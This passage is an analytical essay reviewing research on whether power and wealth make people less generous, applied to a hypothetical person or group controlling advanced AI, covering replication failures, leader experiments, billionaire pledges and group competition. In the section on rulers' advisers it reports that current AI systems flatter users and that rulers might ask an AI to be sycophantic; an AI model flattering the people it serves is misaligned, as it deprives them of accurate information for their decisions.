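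In another experiment, 42 students did the same writing exercise and then read a story in which a colleague takes them to a restaurant recommended by a friend of his, and the meal is bad. The colleague emails the friend that it was "marvelous, just marvelous". The students knew he was being sarcastic, but the friend had no way of knowing. Students who had recalled having power were more likely to think the friend would notice the sarcasm, as if he knew what they knew. The gap was 0.77 standard deviations.

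*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) repeated the email experiment with 2,969 people from 20 universities and an online pool. The gap shrank to 0.03 standard deviations, with a plausible range of −0.04 to 0.10.

The forehead experiment has not replicated well either. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated it in person and ran a version online with American and British participants. Only the American online sample leaned in the predicted direction. The overall odds ratio, which would be 1 if power made no difference, was 0.85, with a range of 0.55 to 1.33. The original percentages give an odds ratio of about 3.6, or 0.28 if the ratio is inverted, and both are far outside that range.

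Lammers et al. found that the effect of the writing exercise depends on how easily people can recall an experience of power, and they offer this as one explanation for the failed replications. *How interpersonal power affects empathic accuracy* adds that researchers don't control how people remember the experience. Somebody who dwells on the details may be in a more analytical frame of mind than somebody who just relives the feeling. But Ebersole and colleagues found no larger effect among people who wrote more about their experience.

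These failures are weak evidence about presidents and chief executives, who hold actual power rather than recalling the feeling of it in a written paragraph. But they remove much of the support for a claim that psychologists still repeat. *On power and its corrupting effects*, a 2023 review, cites research that elevated power may hinder perspective-taking.

### Compassion, and the missing middle group

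In *Power, distress, and compassion* (2008), Gerben van Kleef and colleagues had students tell each other face to face about events that had caused them suffering. Listeners with a higher sense of power felt less distress and less compassion. Compassion is more relevant to sharing than the perspective-taking measured by having people draw a letter on their foreheads, because a controller who understood exactly how hungry people felt might still not care.

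But according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Are Power and Compassion Mutually Exclusive?*, the researchers used a questionnaire to find out which students already felt powerful. They did not give anyone power, so feeling powerful may make people colder, or cold people may feel more powerful because other people's troubles don't weigh on them. Either explanation could also fit the stingy councillors in the imaginary town.

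Experiments that do assign power at random often lack a neutral group, so they can't show whether high power or low power caused the difference. *Low power individuals in social power research* (Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 399 studies and found that 64% compared only people with high power and people with low power. Only 17% also included a neutral group. If a third of students who had been thinking about something unrelated would also draw the E for themselves, then recalling power would have changed nothing, and recalling powerlessness would have made people more attentive to others. Researchers who compared only high with low power still credited the difference to high power about half the time, and to low power only 6% of the time.

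The neutral group is the right comparison for a future controller, because someone who wins control of AI will usually have been a successful executive or politician beforehand, not a subordinate. If much of the measured difference between powerful and powerless people comes from the powerless being unusually careful, gaining power would change such a person less than the experiments suggest.

### Leaders with real money to divide

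Having people write about power is a poor substitute for giving it to them. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, gave students actual control over other students' pay. They recruited 478 people from a Swiss business school and picked 162 at random as leaders. The rest were followers. They sat in the same room, did not know who their leader was and had no say.

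Each leader had either one follower or three and made one decision. By default, the leader earned slightly more than each follower. A generous option cost the leader 10 points and raised a follower's pay by 20. A selfish option gave the leader 50 more points and took 60 from the followers in total. Some leaders also had a very selfish option, which gave them 150 points and took 180. The table gives the estimated chance that a leader chose one of the selfish options.

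| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

In a second study, with 240 students, Bendahan and colleagues followed 168 leaders over 15 rounds. Before appointing the leaders, they asked the students what a responsible leader should choose. About 3% named the selfish option, and the researchers announced the result to everyone. All leaders then played five rounds with one follower and three options. For the next five rounds, 72 randomly chosen leaders had two more followers, and for the last five they also had the very selfish option.

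Most leaders who had not called the selfish option responsible broke their own rule by choosing it at least once in the last ten rounds. Only 19% of those with extra power avoided it throughout, compared with 47% of those without.

The students had filled in a personality questionnaire several weeks earlier. Those who scored high on honesty made fewer selfish choices at the start, but extra power increased selfishness about as much in honest leaders as in dishonest ones. Choosing honest leaders would therefore help, but it would not stop power from making them more selfish. The effect of extra power did vary with testosterone, and was more than twice as large in leaders with high levels as in those with low levels.

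This is the best experimental evidence that power corrupts, but the extra power also changed the leaders' options. With one follower, the selfish option in the second study cut that person's pay from 70 points to 10. With three, it cut each person's pay from 70 to 50. The total loss was the same, but no follower was left with almost nothing. The fourth option tripled the leader's possible gain. A leader whose concern for other people had not changed might therefore find the selfish option easier to justify and the fourth option harder to resist.

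Time in charge did not seem to corrupt leaders by itself. For leaders whose power stayed the same, the estimated chance of choosing selfishly in all five rounds of a stage was 14%, then 13%, then 15%. For leaders who gained power, it rose from 20% to 25% to 39%.

The stakes also differ from those in the argument that a winner would give up little by sharing. In the second study, a leader who refused the basic selfish option earned 100 points instead of 150, a third less. Taking the extra 50 points, which cost others 60, shows only that the leader valued a follower's point at less than five-sixths of their own. Nearly everyone values strangers' money at less than that, and a winner who gives up little by sharing could care far less about others and still share.

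### What the average of many experiments hides

*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants. On average, it found no significant effect of feeling powerful on how much people helped, gave or cooperated. But the results varied widely, depending most on whether anyone would notice the good deed.

| Who could see the act | Number of results | Effect of power on generosity | Plausible range |
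|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 10 | 0.75 SD | 0.32 to 1.17 |
| Nobody | 13 | −0.37 SD | −0.76 to 0.02 |
| Not specified | 83 | −0.11 SD | −0.27 to 0.06 |

The wording of the request mattered in a similar way. Power raised generosity by 0.72 standard deviations when an appeal stressed what the giver would gain, but made almost no difference when it stressed what other people would gain. People who felt powerful seem to have become more generous mainly when generosity was useful to them.

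The middle row is the closest match for a controller who needed nobody's good opinion. Taken at face value, its effect of −0.37 means about 64% of people with low power are more generous in private than the average person with high power. That estimate rests on only 13 results, and its range just includes zero.

In more than a dozen of the listed results, the effect also has the opposite sign from its range, such as −0.88 with a range of 0.62 to 1.14. Zhu and colleagues may have reversed the signs of results that the original papers had scored in the opposite direction and forgotten to reverse the ranges, which would be harmless. If the signs themselves are wrong, power looks better than they reported.

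More recent work also casts doubt on the middle row. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) looked at kind acts that could not improve the actor's standing, to separate real concern from self-promotion. Having more power increased such behaviour more than having more status did. Status here means the respect of other people, which is close to prestige. The result is evidence against the expectation that respect keeps people kind while power makes them selfish.

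### Politicians who almost lost

The power people are given in laboratory studies lasts for minutes. To learn what years in office do to people, researchers would like to assign offices by lottery, as in the imaginary town. Very close elections are similar to a lottery, because candidates who win by a few votes should, on average, be much like those who lose by a few.

*Effect of Holding Office on the Behavior of Politicians* (Enemark, Gibson and colleagues, 2016) compared Zambian politicians who had narrowly won an election with others who had narrowly lost. Both groups played games for money that measured reciprocity, or how far people repay good treatment with good treatment. The winners reciprocated more, so holding office had apparently made them more cooperative.

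The Zambian result is some of the strongest evidence against the simple version of "power corrupts", because it concerns real politicians and largely removes the effect of selection. But politics also rewards reciprocity. A politician who doesn't return favours soon runs out of allies, although returning them too faithfully may be corrupt. A controller with obedient AI would have no allies to keep. The result suggests that people in office learn whatever the office requires, and controlling advanced AI would require very little consideration for anyone.

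### The argument that secure power purifies

In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Seth Herd argues that the struggle for power, rather than power itself, has made rulers worse. Many kings could expect torture and death for themselves and their families if they lost their thrones. Herd argues that a controller with a loyal superintelligence and no rivals would be the first in history to be free of that fear, and that such secure power "probably purifies".

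He means that a ruler's values would become more consistent over time. Someone who cared about others a little more than they resented them would, after decades of safety and reflection, care about them more wholeheartedly. Herd observes that happy, fulfilled people hardly ever abuse those in their power, and that a controller could ask the AI how to become happy. He also thinks most people would rather be great heroes than great villains if both were equally easy, and that few could hold a grudge for centuries. But a sadist would become a more consistent sadist, which is the main reason he puts the risk of a truly horrible outcome at 1% to 10% rather than zero.

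Bad information is the other half of Herd's explanation for past misery. He gives the example of a Soviet regional party chief who promised Nikita Khrushchev he would triple meat production. The chief had so many animals slaughtered to meet the target that he crippled production for years. Herd thinks such mistakes killed many more people under dictatorships than malice did. An honest and extremely capable AI would have told Khrushchev that the promise was impossible to keep.

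His opponent, cousin_it, thinks the size of the gap in power matters more than the ruler's safety, and cites Leopold II's different treatment of Belgians and Congolese. Leopold wanted labour to produce rubber, whereas a controller with AI would need nobody's labour, so cousin_it turns to the Native Americans, whom the early United States drove out or killed. That example is imperfect too, because settlers wanted their land. He also asks why a ruler with resources to spare would spend them on the humans who happen to exist, instead of picking a few favourites or creating more agreeable beings.

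The last point is hard to answer from history. It also shows that the cheap-sharing argument assumes a controller with some goodwill would direct it at everyone alive.

### Leaders who fear losing their place

Psychologists have tested Herd's claim about insecurity. Jon Maner and Nicole Mead ran five experiments for *The Essential Tension Between Leadership and Power* (2010). Most leaders acted in their group's interest. But when leaders could lose their position, those with a strong wish to dominate others protected themselves at the group's expense, while leaders without that wish did not. The leaders who wished to dominate withheld useful information, excluded a highly skilled member, and kept a capable one from influencing the task.

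Feenstra, Jordan and colleagues (2020) similarly found in *Antecedents of Leaders' Power Sharing* that leaders in unstable positions trusted their subordinates less and shared less power with them.

Both results support Herd. Contests for control probably favour people who like to dominate, so security could improve the kind of leader who tends to win. The Ottoman sultans who gave rich districts to harmless relatives and strangled their brothers fit the same pattern.

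But Maner and Mead's leaders were in no physical danger and stood to lose only a temporary rank in a psychology experiment, so physical safety may not be enough. One commenter pointed out that many people today are safe and comfortable but still worry constantly about what others think of them. Herd agreed that a controller might too, but he considers this a much milder pressure and thinks the easiest way to win people's good opinion is to give them what they want. However, a controller who wanted to be the most admired scientist or composer alive might not welcome brilliant rivals.

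The same leaders stopped sabotaging their own groups when they were competing against a rival group. They presumably treated talented members better because they needed them to win. A controller with no rivals and no need for talented people would not have that reason to behave well.

The experiments also don't show that removing every threat makes people generous. Bendahan's leaders had perfectly secure power, within the limits of a laboratory, because their followers could not refuse, retaliate, replace them or find out who they were. Between 39% and 78% of the leaders still took the selfish payout. Herd could fairly answer that these leaders were students who wanted the money, whereas his ruler would have everything. In that case his argument depends mostly on abundance and much less on security.

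### Cruelty as a means

Davidson's point that people with dark traits often behave badly to get something also depends on abundance. A critic of Herd's essay found this kind of reasoning perverse. The critic argued that everyone gets chances to profit by hurting somebody weaker, and decent people differ from others in not taking them. In the critic's view, saying that past rulers tortured and robbed only when they gained from it accurately describes bad people but doesn't excuse them. Herd replied that the critic had not engaged with his argument, which is that most powerful people have more empathy than sadism, and that this is enough for a good future on average once they can no longer profit from hurting others.

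Both can be right because they answer different questions. A man who burns a village to save a little money on rubber may still have the small A needed to share when sharing requires giving up little. The critic's stronger point is that such a man would also hurt people for amusement or out of irritation. Abundance doesn't remove those motives, and it might make a ruler more irritated by other people's objections.

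### Whether rulers would listen

Herd's argument relies heavily on an AI adviser being honest with the ruler. He admits that current AI systems flatter their users a great deal. But he expects an AI able to outthink everyone to be good at telling truth from fiction, so it would flatter a ruler only on request. He argues that asking an AI to soften its criticism is a deliberate act, and harder to forget than ordinary self-deception.

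According to cousin_it, rulers would make that request at once, because they have always preferred yes-men. He cites the American government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict it. But that dispute was about what the military may do with the models, and a government that wants no limits on military use can still want accurate information. Herd gives better support in a footnote, where he concedes that people tend to avoid anyone who raises painful questions, and that this will lead them to tell their AI to be sycophantic.

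A ruler could also keep the adviser honest but ignore its advice. *On power and its corrupting effects* links power to overconfidence and to discounting advice. Human advisers who are ignored can at least resign or leak information, but an obedient AI would presumably keep giving the same good advice.

A ruler can believe the advice they get and still have no reason to care. Under British rule, India suffered famines that killed many millions, and it has had none on that scale since independence. cousin_it sees this as a reason to spread power widely. It is also evidence against blaming ignorance for most deaths under unaccountable rule, because British officials often knew that people were starving, but the starving could not vote them out.

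### A very long time in charge

If power changed a controller's character only once, the effects measured in the laboratory would be far too small to undermine the cheap-sharing argument. In the goodwill model, a controller with A = 0.01 gave everyone about $150,000 a year. If taking power halved A, everyone would still get about $75,000.

Slow change in one direction could ruin it, because a controller might rule for centuries. If A falls by 5% a year, after 100 years it will be less than 1% of its original value, and the gift will have shrunk to about $900. If A rises by 5% a year instead, the controller will end up giving away more than half of everything. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why Herd thinks a ruler's starting values matter less than the direction in which they change. In this example, his optimism requires a starting goodwill weight above zero, because 5% growth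 leaves a weight of zero unchanged and makes a weight of −0.01 more negative.

No experiment has measured such a trend. Leaders whose power stayed the same showed none over the 15 rounds of Bendahan's study, and the Zambian politicians changed for the better while they still needed other people.

Another commenter doubted that rulers would spend their time reflecting. In this view, people usually examine their lives because something is wrong, and a person whose every wish comes true has endless distractions. The commenter compared such a ruler to a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and never has to grow up. The AI could also steer the ruler's reflection towards Christianity or Scientology as easily as towards kindness to everyone, depending on how its makers had trained it.

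A ruler might also make an irreversible choice first. Suppose that each year there is a chance a that the controller begins the kind of reflection Herd hopes for, and a chance b that the controller permanently locks in some worse plan, perhaps by having the AI alter the controller's own mind. The chance that reflection comes first is roughly

a/(a + b)

The formula doesn't include the length of the reign, so if a is 1% and b is 2%, reflection comes first a third of the time, even for a ruler who lives forever. If b is 0.1%, it comes first about 91% of the time. Herd believes b is small, because a person with secure power has no need to commit and would lose freedom by doing so. But a ruler who was certain of being right, and worried that their resolve would weaken, would have a reason to commit early.

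Herd focuses mostly on the long-run outcome, and he grants that the years, decades or centuries before it could be rough. People who hope to live on a controller's generosity would have to get through that period first.

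## Whether the rich give more or less

A controller of advanced AI would be richer and more powerful than anyone in history. According to the cheap-sharing argument, such wealth should make giving easier, because the same gift takes a smaller part of a larger fortune. But about fifteen years ago, several well-publicised psychology studies suggested that richer people are less generous.

### Bad drivers and sweets meant for children

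The psychologist Paul Piff and colleagues reported in *Having less, giving more* (2010) that people of lower social class helped others more. Researchers measure class by income, education and occupation, or by asking people how they rank in society. Across four studies with roughly 80 to 155 participants each, lower-class participants gave a stranger more points in a dictator game, thought people should give a larger part of their salary to charity, and spent more time helping a lab partner who had turned up late.

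Two years later the team turned to rule-breaking, reporting seven studies in *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (Piff, Stancato and colleagues, 2012). In one, a hidden observer at a Californian pedestrian crossing rated 152 approaching cars from 1 to 5 for status while a colleague tried to cross. About 35% of drivers failed to stop, and drivers of expensive-looking cars did so most often. But only five cars were in the lowest category and 13 in the highest.

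Another study tried to make people feel rich or poor. About 130 participants compared themselves with people at either the very bottom or top of society. The experimenter then offered them a jar of sweets, saying the sweets were for children in a nearby laboratory but participants could take some. Those who had compared themselves with the poorest people took 1.17 sweets on average, and the others took 0.60.

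Piff and colleagues thought richer people behaved worse partly because they saw less wrong with greed. When the researchers asked participants to list three benefits of greed, lower-class participants became as willing as upper-class ones to take bribes or steal cash at work.

All seven studies supported the theory, which is a reason for doubt. Francis, a critic, calculated that even if the effects were real, seven studies this small would all succeed only about 2% of the time, equivalent to a 57% chance of success for each study. Some unsuccessful studies or analyses had probably gone unreported.

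### Larger studies

*A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class* (Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle, 2015) used national surveys from Germany, the United States and other countries, some with more than 30,000 respondents. Higher-class people were more likely to give to charity, gave a larger percentage of their income, and volunteered more. They were also more trusting and trustworthy in a game played for money with a stranger. None of the paper's eight studies found that richer people were less generous.

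Korndörfer and colleagues also explained why some earlier surveys had made the poor look more generous. Among American households that gave anything, the lowest income groups gave 4.3% of their income and the highest gave 2.1%. But poor households are less likely to give at all. Suppose 30 out of 100 poor households give 4.3% and 80 out of 100 rich ones give 2.1%. Averaged over all households in each group, the poor then give 1.3% and the rich give 1.7%.

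Other researchers repeated Piff's experiments with larger samples. Most of them preregistered their methods, recording them before collecting data so that they could not pick a flattering analysis afterwards. Stamos's *Having less, giving more?* (2020) described two such replications of the 2010 studies, one of which closely followed the original dictator game with Californian students. Neither found the link between class and generosity. *The relationship between social class and unethical and prosocial (traffic) behavior* (2023) repeated the crossing study with 374 drivers in Austria. About 19% failed to stop, and the status of the car made no difference. *Social Status and Unethical Behavior*, which reported two replications of Piff's driving studies, did not find the original effect either.

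*Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries* (Batruch, Sommet and Autin, 2025) reports the largest replication, a survey of 33,536 people in the United States, France, Switzerland and India. It repeated a study by Piff in which participants imagined hiring someone for a job that would soon disappear and said how likely they were to tell the candidate so. Piff had found that richer people were less honest. In the replication, they were slightly more honest in three countries and not clearly different in Switzerland.

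Richer people did feel more entitled than poorer people in every country studied except Switzerland. In the United States the link was about 0.25, which is large for this field. So people can believe they deserve more than others without being more willing to deceive, at least in an imaginary job interview.

### Envelopes for the wrong house

Surveys depend on what people say about themselves, and participants in experiments know that someone is watching. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021) avoided both problems in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*. They used home values to pick rich and poor households at random in a Dutch city, then delivered envelopes to them that were addressed to someone else. Some envelopes visibly contained cash, while others contained a payment order that only the addressee could use.

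The rich households returned more envelopes. In an earlier version of the paper, Andreoni and colleagues argued that this did not show that they were kinder. A €20 note is worth more to a poor family, and poverty also leaves people with less time and attention for other people's post. Once the economists allowed for these pressures, rich and poor seemed to care about the addressee equally and to differ mainly in how much money they had.

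This supports the cheap-sharing argument. If rich and poor have similar goodwill weights, and the rich behave better because behaving well is a smaller sacrifice for them, then a controller with an ordinary goodwill weight should behave very well. But returning an envelope means giving back someone else's property, and most people who would return a stranger's €20 would not give a stranger €20 of their own.

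### A small average and what lies behind it

In 2025 Junhui Wu and colleagues combined 1,106 results from 471 studies, with more than 2.3 million participants in 60 societies. The average correlation between social class and helping others was 0.065, as Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reports in *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis*. Someone two standard deviations above average in class would be only 0.13 standard deviations more helpful than average. The correlation was 0.079 for actual help that took time or money and 0.039 for intentions to help.

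Some differences behind the average matter for a controller. Most of the figures below come from *Supplemental Material for Social Class and Prosociality*.

| Kind of helping | Correlation with social class |
|---|---|
| Actual behaviour, as reported by the person or someone else | 0.104 |
| Actual behaviour, as observed by researchers | 0.016 |
| In public | 0.065 |
| In private | 0.016 |
| For or through an organisation | 0.082 |
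| For a stranger | 0.015 |

A controller who needed nobody's approval would decide in private whether to help billions of strangers. In the settings most like that, class made almost no difference to generosity. One explanation is that richer people give for show, or exaggerate how much they give. Another is that researchers mostly observe people in laboratory games, where the sums are too small for wealth to matter. Batruch and colleagues tested whether richer people give for show by letting people give away raffle tickets either publicly or privately, and found no sign that richer people were generous only in public.

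Stark, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke reanalysed 513 of these results to see when social class affects how much people help others (*Integrating the sociocultural and economic effects of social class on prosocial behavior*, 2026). They expected richer people to help more when helping costs money, because richer people can better afford it. They expected this gap to shrink when the helper deals directly with the person in need, because working-class people are more used to relying on one another.

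Without direct contact, social class and helping correlated at 0.12 when helping cost money and 0.08 when it was free. With direct contact, the correlation was 0.02 in both cases. The effect of contact looks reliable, but the effect of cost is less certain because the number of studies in each category doesn't match the totals given for costly and free helping. The two totals seem to have been swapped. If the category labels were swapped instead, the correlation without contact would be higher when helping was free.

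### What "costs little" means

The reanalysis counts help as free if it takes no money, even if it takes hours. In the cheap-sharing argument, "cheap" means that the giver barely notices the gift, even if it is enormous. Richer people find a given sum easier to part with, so studies of donations are closer to this sense than studies of free help are.

In an experiment in the same paper, Stark and colleagues tested on a tiny scale how giving changes with wealth. They gave 958 people either $0.50 or $2 to divide with a partner. In the dictator game, people with $2 gave away $0.55 on average and people with $0.50 gave about $0.15. Stark and colleagues emphasise that people with more money gave more, but the shares they gave were nearly the same, at 28% and 30%. The logarithmic model of sharing predicts this, because in that model the fraction given away depends on goodwill and not on wealth.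 But the experiment doesn't show whether the fraction would stay the same for someone with a trillion dollars, who could fund ambitious projects that someone with $2 could not.

Rich people may also be generous only with what they have plenty of. PsyPost's *People with higher socioeconomic status are more charitable with their money* describes an experiment in which participants divided either $15 or the time needed for a boring task. Higher-status people were more generous with money and more selfish with time. A controller could have AI look after everyone, so sharing would take very little of the controller's time.

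Being able to give with little sacrifice doesn't make someone want to give, as Yudkowsky's comparison with Bernard Arnault showed. Even generous people mostly give to causes close to them. Only about 5% of American charitable giving goes to international causes, and much of the rest goes to churches, universities and hospitals that the donors know. A controller could be very generous in this way and still do little for most of humanity.

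### Dutch millionaires

Surveys include few people with large fortunes, so for their 2015 paper *Giving Behavior of Millionaires*, Paul Smeets, Rob Bauer and Uri Gneezy recruited more than 600 customers of a Dutch bank who had at least €1 million in their accounts. Some played a dictator game with €100 and a partner on a low income, and gave away about €71 on average. Ordinary participants in dictator games typically give away about 28% of the money.

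Other millionaires played a version in which the partner could reject an offer, leaving both with nothing. They gave somewhat less than the millionaires whose partners had no such power, even though the risk of rejection was a reason to give more. Everyone under a controller would be as powerless as those partners, so this is probably the most encouraging experiment for the cheap-sharing argument.

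The study also has limits. The €71 was 0.007% of a €1 million fortune, and it came from the researchers. The millionaires had agreed to take part, and the researchers presented them with a poor recipient and asked for a decision. The result doesn't show what they did with their own fortunes. A controller of advanced AI might never face such a clear request, or might tell an AI to stop passing requests on.

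### What billionaires have given

*Forbes* calculated that the 400 richest Americans on its 2023 list had given more than $250 billion to charity over their lifetimes, but this was less than 6% of their combined wealth. The magazine doesn't count money that donors have put into their own foundations until the foundations pay it out.

A few people account for much of the total given. By 2023 the investor Warren Buffett had given away more than $50 billion, about a fifth of the total. Excluding him lowers the group's figure to about 4.5%. If one member of the list took control of AI, how much was shared would depend on that person's generosity, not the group's average.

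Even so, 4.5% is far more than the cheap-sharing argument requires. In the model with logarithmic values, a controller with a goodwill weight of 0.01 gives away 1% and everybody becomes rich. A pessimist can reply that people with several billion dollars could give away half without living any differently, and hardly any do. They don't keep their money out of fear of going without, so more wealth may not remove their reason for keeping it.

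Many billionaires have promised much more. Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates started the Giving Pledge in 2010, and more than 250 individuals and couples have since signed it. They promise to give more than half their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills. The pledge is a moral commitment, not a contract, and nobody checks whether signers keep it.

The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing think tank critical of billionaire philanthropy, reviewed the Giving Pledge in 2025. Of the 57 American individuals and couples who signed in the first year, 32 were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had grown by 283%, or 166% after inflation. Only one living couple among the first-year signers, Laura and John Arnold, had given away more than half of their wealth. Of 22 signers who had died, eight had kept the pledge.

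Fast-growing fortunes make promises like these hard to keep. A founder worth $10 billion might give away $3 billion over 15 years while the rest grew to $27 billion. The gifts would then be only 10% of the $30 billion total. The $3 billion matters more than the percentage to people who need the medicine it could buy, but the percentage is a better guide to how the founder would behave with a much larger fortune.

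### Pledges by AI founders

Several people who founded or run leading AI companies have made pledges of their own.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has signed the Giving What We Can pledge. *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* lists him as member number 43, so he joined when the organisation was small and long before he was rich. He is therefore unlikely to have signed to improve an AI company's reputation. Scott Alexander's moon example treats the pledge as 10% of Amodei's wealth, but the standard version covers 10% of income and isn't legally binding. A founder whose shares rise by $10 billion has no income from them until he sells, so he could keep the standard pledge and give away very little of his fortune.

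Amodei has since promised far more. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. The essay doesn't mention a deadline for the founders' gifts or any way to enforce the promise.

Elon Musk of xAI signed the Giving Pledge in 2012, and in 2021 he gave Tesla shares worth about $5.7 billion to charity. Much of his giving goes through the Musk Foundation, which American law requires to pay out roughly 5% of its assets each year. In 2023 the foundation paid out $237 million, which was about 0.1% of Musk's wealth at the time and $421 million less than the legal minimum.

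Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta also builds advanced AI, signed the Giving Pledge in 2010. In 2015 he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, promised to give 99% of their Facebook shares to good causes during their lives. They set up a limited liability company for this instead of a charitable foundation. The company can also invest in businesses and pay for political campaigns, and it has no required minimum payout.

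Sam Altman and his husband Oliver Mulherin signed the Giving Pledge in May 2024. In their pledge letter, they wrote that they will focus on technology that helps create abundance. Someone could fully keep that promise by funding fusion research, without giving any money to poor people.

Neither the Giving Pledge nor Giving What We Can publishes how much each member has paid, so outsiders mostly have to rely on what the founders say they have given. Donations by OpenAI's nonprofit, which isn't anyone's personal fortune, are a little easier to check. In May 2026 it committed $250 million to helping workers and communities cope with AI, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*. That is about 0.2% of the $130 billion stake it received in 2025.

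According to the same article, Musk favours a "universal HIGH INCOME" paid by the federal government, Altman would give everyone access to AI computing power, and OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund and taxes on the returns from AI. A tax would bind its supporters in a way that a pledge doesn't, so a founder's support for one is a better sign of willingness to share than it may seem, provided the founder still supports it when Congress is about to vote.

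Amodei also appeals to billionaires' self-interest, warning that if they don't support a good tax on AI wealth, "they'll inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob". This may persuade a billionaire in 2026, but a controller with an obedient army of machines would have no reason to fear a mob.

### What 1%, 6% and 10% would provide

The table compares a hypothetical AI founder who has $1 trillion with a controller who has a thousand times as much. It shows the one-time payment each of 8 billion people would receive if the owner gave away 1%, 6% (the upper limit *Forbes* found), 10% (Alexander's example), or 80% (the share Anthropic's founders have promised).

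| Share given away | From $1 trillion | From $1 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.25 | $1,250 |
| 6% | $7.50 | $7,500 |
| 10% | $12.50 | $12,500 |
| 80% | $100 | $100,000 |

No founder today is rich enough to support the world, however generous. If a founder had a fortune of $1 quadrillion, about twice all the private wealth that exists today, giving away 10% of it would help poor people enormously but would not replace a lifetime of wages.

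People without jobs would need an income, not a single payment. If investments return 5% a year after inflation, paying everyone $15,000 a year, which is today's average output per person, would take a fund of $300,000 each, or $2.4 quadrillion in total. To provide that fund, a controller who gave away 10% of their fortune would need to have $24 quadrillion, one who gave away 6% would need $40 quadrillion, and one who gave away 1% would need $240 quadrillion.

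A controller who gives 1% instead of 10% needs to be ten times as rich to give the same amount, which takes between three and four doublings of wealth. If AI made the economy double every year, people would wait less than four extra years to receive as much from the stingier controller.

### Why ordinary incomes are a poor guide

In the American figures on donors, the richest group earned about 15 times as much as the poorest. A controller with $120 quadrillion a year, the income in the earlier model, would have about a trillion times the income of someone earning $120,000. A trend across a 15-fold difference in income is very weak evidence of how someone with a trillion times more would give, especially when the correlation is only 0.065.

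Two people can also give the same amount at the incomes surveys cover but differ at much higher ones. One gives away 2% of any income, while the other gives 2% until everyone they feel responsible for is comfortable, then puts the rest into a plan to settle other galaxies. At $50,000 a year, both give $1,000.

Foreign aid from rich countries allows a longer comparison, although governments are not individuals. In the early 1960s these countries gave about 0.5% of their national income in aid. By 2024 their people were roughly three times as rich and the amount of aid had grown a great deal, but it had fallen to about 0.33% of national income.

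Ordinary rich people also have reasons to give that a controller would lack. Their gifts can lower their tax bills, and a university may name a building after them. They also know they will die and can't use their money afterwards. Most signers of the Giving Pledge can still keep their word by leaving half their fortune in a will, without living less comfortably. If AI brings the medical advances that many of its developers expect, a controller might live for centuries, and a promise to give everything away at death would do very little for anyone alive now.

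## When the controller is a group

A controller could be a company's board, the leadership of a ruling party or a cabinet. Such a group may treat outsiders differently than its members would on their own. Psychologists have repeatedly found that groups compete with other groups more than individuals compete with other individuals, which they call the *discontinuity effect*. If the effect extends to sharing, a group of people with ordinary goodwill could share less than most of them would alone.

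### The discontinuity effect

Most experiments on the effect use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two sides decides whether to cooperate or compete without knowing what the other will do. Wildschut and Insko (2025), in *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition*, used these payoffs, in credits that students could exchange for a reward:

| | They cooperate | They compete |
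|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | You get 60, they get 60 | You get 20, they get 80 |
| **You compete** | You get 80, they get 20 | You get 40, they get 40 |

Competing earns you 20 more credits whatever the other side does, and it leaves them with 40 fewer. You would therefore cooperate only if you valued their credits at least half as much as your own, or if you thought cheating was wrong. Sharing requires far less goodwill than that when the controller gives up little by doing it, so people who compete in this game might still be generous controllers.

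With these payoffs, 43% of the University of Southampton students who played as individuals competed. Among students who believed they were voting as part of a group of about ten, 69% did, although they never spoke to the other members.

*Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) combined 130 comparisons between groups and individuals and found that groups were generally more competitive. The gap was larger when the conflict of interest was severe, when members made a joint decision instead of individual ones, and when the players could communicate freely. It was smaller when the researchers programmed the opponent to repay each move in kind than when the opponent always cooperated or could choose its own moves.

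Some of these conditions would make a ruling group look worse than its members, because it would decide jointly and the people it ruled could not retaliate if treated badly. But the conflict of interest would be mild if the group could make everyone comfortable with a thousandth of its income.

The effect may occur even when only one side is a group. McGlynn and Harding (2009), in *Individual-group discontinuity in group-individual interactions*, had individuals play ten rounds against either another individual or a group of two to eight people. Pairs of individuals cooperated more than an individual and a group did.

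### What remains when nobody is a threat

Distrust explains part of the discontinuity effect. People expect worse treatment from a group than from an individual, and a player who expects to be cheated has a reason to compete first. A group that ruled over powerless people would have no such reason.

Groups also compete more than individuals when they have nothing to fear. Wildschut and Insko describe an earlier experiment in which only one side's choice affected the other. The powerful side earned 42 by competing and 33 by cooperating, and competing cut the weaker side's average payoff from 52.5 to 22.5. Powerful groups of three competed more often than powerful individuals did. In another experiment, three groups folded origami figures to trade for money. One group could confiscate what the others had made, and it treated them with "remarkable callousness".

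The 2025 experiment suggests that powerful individuals may compete nearly as often as powerful groups. Most of its 398 students played versions of the game in which one side had more power than the other. Among players who had more control than the other side over the other side's earnings, 87% of group members and 84% of individuals competed. Among players who had more control over their own earnings, 75% of group members and 74% of individuals did. These gaps are far smaller than the 26-percentage-point gap in the game with equal power. The difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, replacing a single controller with a group would make little difference to how competitively the controller behaved.

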